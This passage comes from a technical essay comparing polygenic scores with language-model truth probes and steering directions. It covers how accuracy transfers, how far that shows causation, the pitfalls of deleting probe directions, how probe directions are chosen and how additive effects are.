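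| Correlation between proxy and cause | All weight on the proxy | Equal weight on proxy and cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 81% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 65% |
| −0.9 | 81% | 5% |

If the correlation is 0.9 in the source and 0.3 in the target, a predictor that uses only the proxy keeps a ninth of its accuracy, assuming the best possible R² is the same in both. A predictor that also includes the cause avoids most of this loss.

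As in the earlier genetic example, R² does not show that the correlation in the last row is reversed. AUROC does, as it did for the negated statements that Poulis and colleagues tested.

Relative accuracy therefore depends on how the best possible R² and the squared cosine change between source and target. In the earlier example with one marker, the causal allele's lower frequency reduced the best possible R², and the weaker correlation reduced the squared cosine.

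The formula also helps explain why the weighted cosine predicted the AUROC of truth probes so well, which Ying and colleagues left for future work. Suppose true and false statements are equally common, a probe's outputs follow bell curves of equal width for the two groups, and the target's own probe has a correlation of 0.9 with the label. Weighted cosines of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 then give AUROCs of 0.60, 0.76 and 0.93. These AUROCs lie close to a straight line, 0.5 plus half the cosine. The formula can only approximately match real probes, because Ying and colleagues fitted theirs by logistic regression.

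Statisticians have long known that very different weights can predict equally well. *Fungible weights in multiple regression* (Waller, 2008) shows that with three or more predictors, for any set of weights other than the least-squares weights, infinitely many other sets have the same R². For example, suppose three uncorrelated measurements each have a variance of 1, and only the first affects the label. Weights of (0.9, 0.44, 0), (0.9, −0.44, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.44) all achieve 81% of the best possible R². The second measurement's weight can be positive, negative or zero without changing the accuracy, so we can't learn anything about that measurement from accuracy alone.

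### Does poor transfer expose a non-causal predictor?

A stronger claim would be that transfer is a test for causes. Emneby and colleagues describe anchor regression, a statistical method that relies on a related idea. For example, it can predict hourly bike rentals from temperature, humidity and wind while penalizing the part of the fit that changes from day to day. The reasoning is that weights that differ between days can't be the underlying causal ones.

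That reasoning holds only if the causal effects stay the same, and they can change. The red-hair variants, for example, would no longer affect schooling if the discrimination ended. If the best weights change, either the old weights were not causal or the causal effects have changed.

A fall in accuracy is weaker evidence of proxies than a change in weights. If a score contains only causal variants with the right weights, and their effects are the same everywhere, its weighted cosine is 1 in every population. Its R² will still fall wherever the causal alleles are rarer or people's environments vary more. We therefore need to know which part of the formula changed before treating poor transfer as a sign of proxies.

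The cases already described include every combination of transfer and causal effect:

| | Changing it changes the outcome | Changing it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy carries over | The Huntington's mutation; the truth direction from number comparisons, which also worked on Spanish translations | The imaginary chopsticks marker at a second university; the least-squares probe in Emneby and colleagues' small network |
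| Accuracy falls | The ALDH2 variant, which affects drinking but is rare outside East Asia; most of Ying and colleagues' narrow truth directions | Markers that lose their LD with causal variants in people of African ancestry; the least-squares probe for years of birth |

Some of these cases are stronger than others. The small network's probe passed a fairly easy test, because the new sequences came from the same random process as the old ones. Ying and colleagues' general truth direction may also belong in the top right, since it decoded truth in every set but slightly worsened the model's answers. But they fitted it to all of those sets, so its accuracy on them isn't evidence that it transfers to new data. The narrow directions also had only small effects on answers.

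A probe can transfer well even when the network has learned nothing about the property being probed. In their simulation, Kutluozen and colleagues also tested probes on data outside the range used to fit them. Probes on narrow untrained networks did worse than probes on trained ones, but the gap nearly closed once the networks were wide enough.

Neither transfer nor accuracy proves a causal effect, but either may make one more likely. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studies capitulation, in which a model abandons its answer, by removing a direction associated with it from each of three models. The probes for these directions scored 0.632, 0.710 and 0.778. Removing the direction had an effect only in the model with the highest score, where it reduced changed answers by 4.8 percentage points, even though the probe that scored 0.632 also beat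 chance by a statistically significant margin. Three models are too few to establish a threshold, but a weak probe is probably not a good way to find a cause.

The table also treats causal effect as yes or no, but a direction can have a small or unexpected effect. When Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 of the features that mattered to both the truth probe and the model, 86 of 800 answers changed from "true" to "false" and only 4 changed the other way. Removing the features clearly affected the answers, but it pushed the model toward saying "false" without making it more accurate.

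### What can change between source and target

Scores and probes can lose accuracy for different reasons, because a trait develops after the DNA is inherited, whereas a statement is already true or false before the model computes its activations.

When researchers apply a probe to a new kind of text, they normally don't change the network. The same text still produces the same activations, so any loss of accuracy must come from differences in the text or in how people labelled it. In genetics, a new population may have different patterns of LD and also different diets, schools or medical care, any of which can change a variant's effect. Researchers had to make comparisons within people of mixed ancestry to separate these explanations.

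The probe loses this advantage when a developer retrains the model. Retraining changes the network, so a direction that once separated true statements from false ones may no longer do so.

### Siblings, sentences and edits

Random inheritance gives geneticists a natural experiment. Text doesn't provide one, but researchers can design an experiment, for instance by balancing true and false statements across associated and unassociated names.

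Balancing a set of sentences controls only the properties researchers think to balance. Comparing siblings also removes influences nobody has thought of, as long as siblings share them or chance distributes them. But siblings inherit DNA in long stretches, whereas a researcher can often change one word of a sentence and leave the rest intact.

The largest practical advantage of working with networks is that researchers can edit activations and run the model again. Emneby and colleagues point out that neuroscientists can't test the weights of a brain decoder this way, and geneticists are in much the same position with the weights of a polygenic score. But researchers can easily overestimate how much an edit has removed.

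Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, examined the common practice of deleting a probe's direction and checking whether the model performs worse on its task. After the deletion, Jiang fitted a new probe to the edited activations, and it recovered the original accuracy in every case tested. Other directions still held the information, so the size of the drop in performance could not show whether the model needed that information. Jiang then deleted one direction after another and compared the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions. This test showed that representations that had looked unimportant accounted for most of the model's performance on the task.

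Geneticists would face a similar problem if they dropped one marker from a score and refitted the score. Most of the marker's weight would shift to its neighbours in LD, and accuracy would hardly change, even if the marker were the causal variant.

### Letters and directions

A genetic variant is a physical difference at a particular position in the genome. We may not know which variants affect a disease, but they exist whether or not anyone builds a score. Researchers building a probe, by contrast, have to choose among infinitely many directions in activation space.

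Different methods can give very different directions from the same data. Suppose true and false statements differ by 1 on average in one activation and by 0.1 in another, and the variances within each group are 1 and 0.01. The difference of means points along (1, 0.1). Dividing each difference by its variance gives the direction that best separates the groups, (1, 10), which is 79° from the first. If the data are normally distributed, the AUROC is 0.76 for the first direction and 0.84 for the second.

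Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two extremes for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. To compare steering fairly, they measured each direction's effect at a strength that caused the same disruption on unrelated text. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best probe was.

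A direction close to the difference of means may not steer well, and the best choice varied with the concept and the texts. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examined conflicting instructions, such as whether to answer in plain text or in a structured data format. The direction that best separated the cases scored only 0.156 on the study's measure of successful steering. The average of four probes, each fitted to one kind of conflict, scored 0.530, and no single probe accounted for this effect. We can't tell which direction a network uses just from how each direction was found.

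Variants can also be matched across people by their position in the genome. A marker's weight from a study in Japan refers to a known position in a British person's genome, even if the weight is wrong there. A direction from one network has no meaning in another until someone works out how the two sets of activations correspond. Sadeghi and Becker did this by fitting linear maps between models on ordinary text. A probe carried from one model to another achieved 81–91% of the above-chance accuracy of the second model's own probe. In 11 of 12 comparisons, steering directions lost more of their effect than probes lost of their accuracy, though most of these were inconclusive by the thresholds the researchers had set in advance.

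### Adding effects together

Polygenic scores add up the effects of variants, which would be a poor approximation if variants often changed one another's effects. Kelemen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of deep-learning-based approaches to improve polygenic scores*, tested whether neural networks, which can represent such interactions, predict better. They used data on 125,000 UK Biobank participants of European ancestry and up to 28 traits and diseases.

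The networks were only 93.2% as accurate as linear scores when they used DNA alone, and 94.9% as accurate as linear models when both also used environmental data. This is partly because networks are hard to train on genetic data. A better test of interactions compares the same networks with their nonlinear steps switched on and off. Switching them on improved R² by a median of 6.9% with DNA alone and 3.8% with environmental data added, so interactions seem to contribute a little.

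Even small gains like these can be misleading because of LD. A study may miss a causal variant but measure two markers that each correlate with it imperfectly. Together, the markers may reveal the variant better than their separate effects would suggest, so a network will find an "interaction" where the biology has none. Kelemen and colleagues simulated traits of this kind with purely additive effects, and nonlinear networks still beat linear ones by 1.6%. The gain fell to a negligible 0.2% when they multiplied each marker by a weight that already accounted for LD. They used the same correction for the real traits.

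There are possible exceptions. *Deep integrative models for large-scale human genomics* compared linear and nonlinear models for eight traits in 413,736 people, and a nonlinear model improved the AUROC for type 1 diabetes by 0.04. Linkage disequilibrium might account for part of that gain too.

A good linear fit does not show that genes act independently. Kelemen and colleagues also simulated traits that arose entirely from interactions among groups of four variants, and nonlinear networks still did only about 10% better than linear ones. In a simpler case, two alleles each completely block production of a substance, so having both has no further effect. If 10% of people carry each allele, independently of the other, only 1% carry both. A model that adds the two effects is nearly right for everyone else and explains 95% of the variance.

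Language models are much less additive. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, studied how far shifting an activation along a direction makes a model more likely to produce words related to a concept. For small shifts,

change in the concept's probability ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how much the shift affects the model's output overall. Responsiveness depends on how likely the concept's words already are, and is low if they are very unlikely or almost certain. Alignment is the correlation between how much the model's score for each possible next word changes and whether that word belongs to the concept. All three depend on the text the model is processing.

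Responsiveness has a counterpart in genetics. A shift that multiplies the odds of a word by 2.7 raises its probability from 50% to 73%, but from 1% to only 2.7%. The effect of an allele that multiplies the odds of a disease also depends on the starting probability. Alignment is more of a problem because it can be negative. For instance, a network might multiply two activations, so that raising the first increases the output when the second is positive and decreases it when the second is negative. Shafran and Geva found, across 50 concepts and four model families, that the same direction could promote a concept in one context and suppress it in another.

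They also found that the model's output was sensitive to only about 1% of the activation dimensions, and that these dimensions varied with the context. When they restricted probes to the sensitive dimensions, steering improved by 17–118%, depending on the model, while the probes' accuracy fell by only 3%.

The difference between genes and networks is smaller for prediction than for intervention. In the example with two alleles, removing one allele from someone who carries both restores none of the lost production, because the other allele still blocks production, but the additive model predicts that it will restore 90%. The model fits well because few people carry both alleles, but someone planning to edit genomes would care about exactly those people. Steering a network carries the same risk when it produces activations that rarely occur in normal use.
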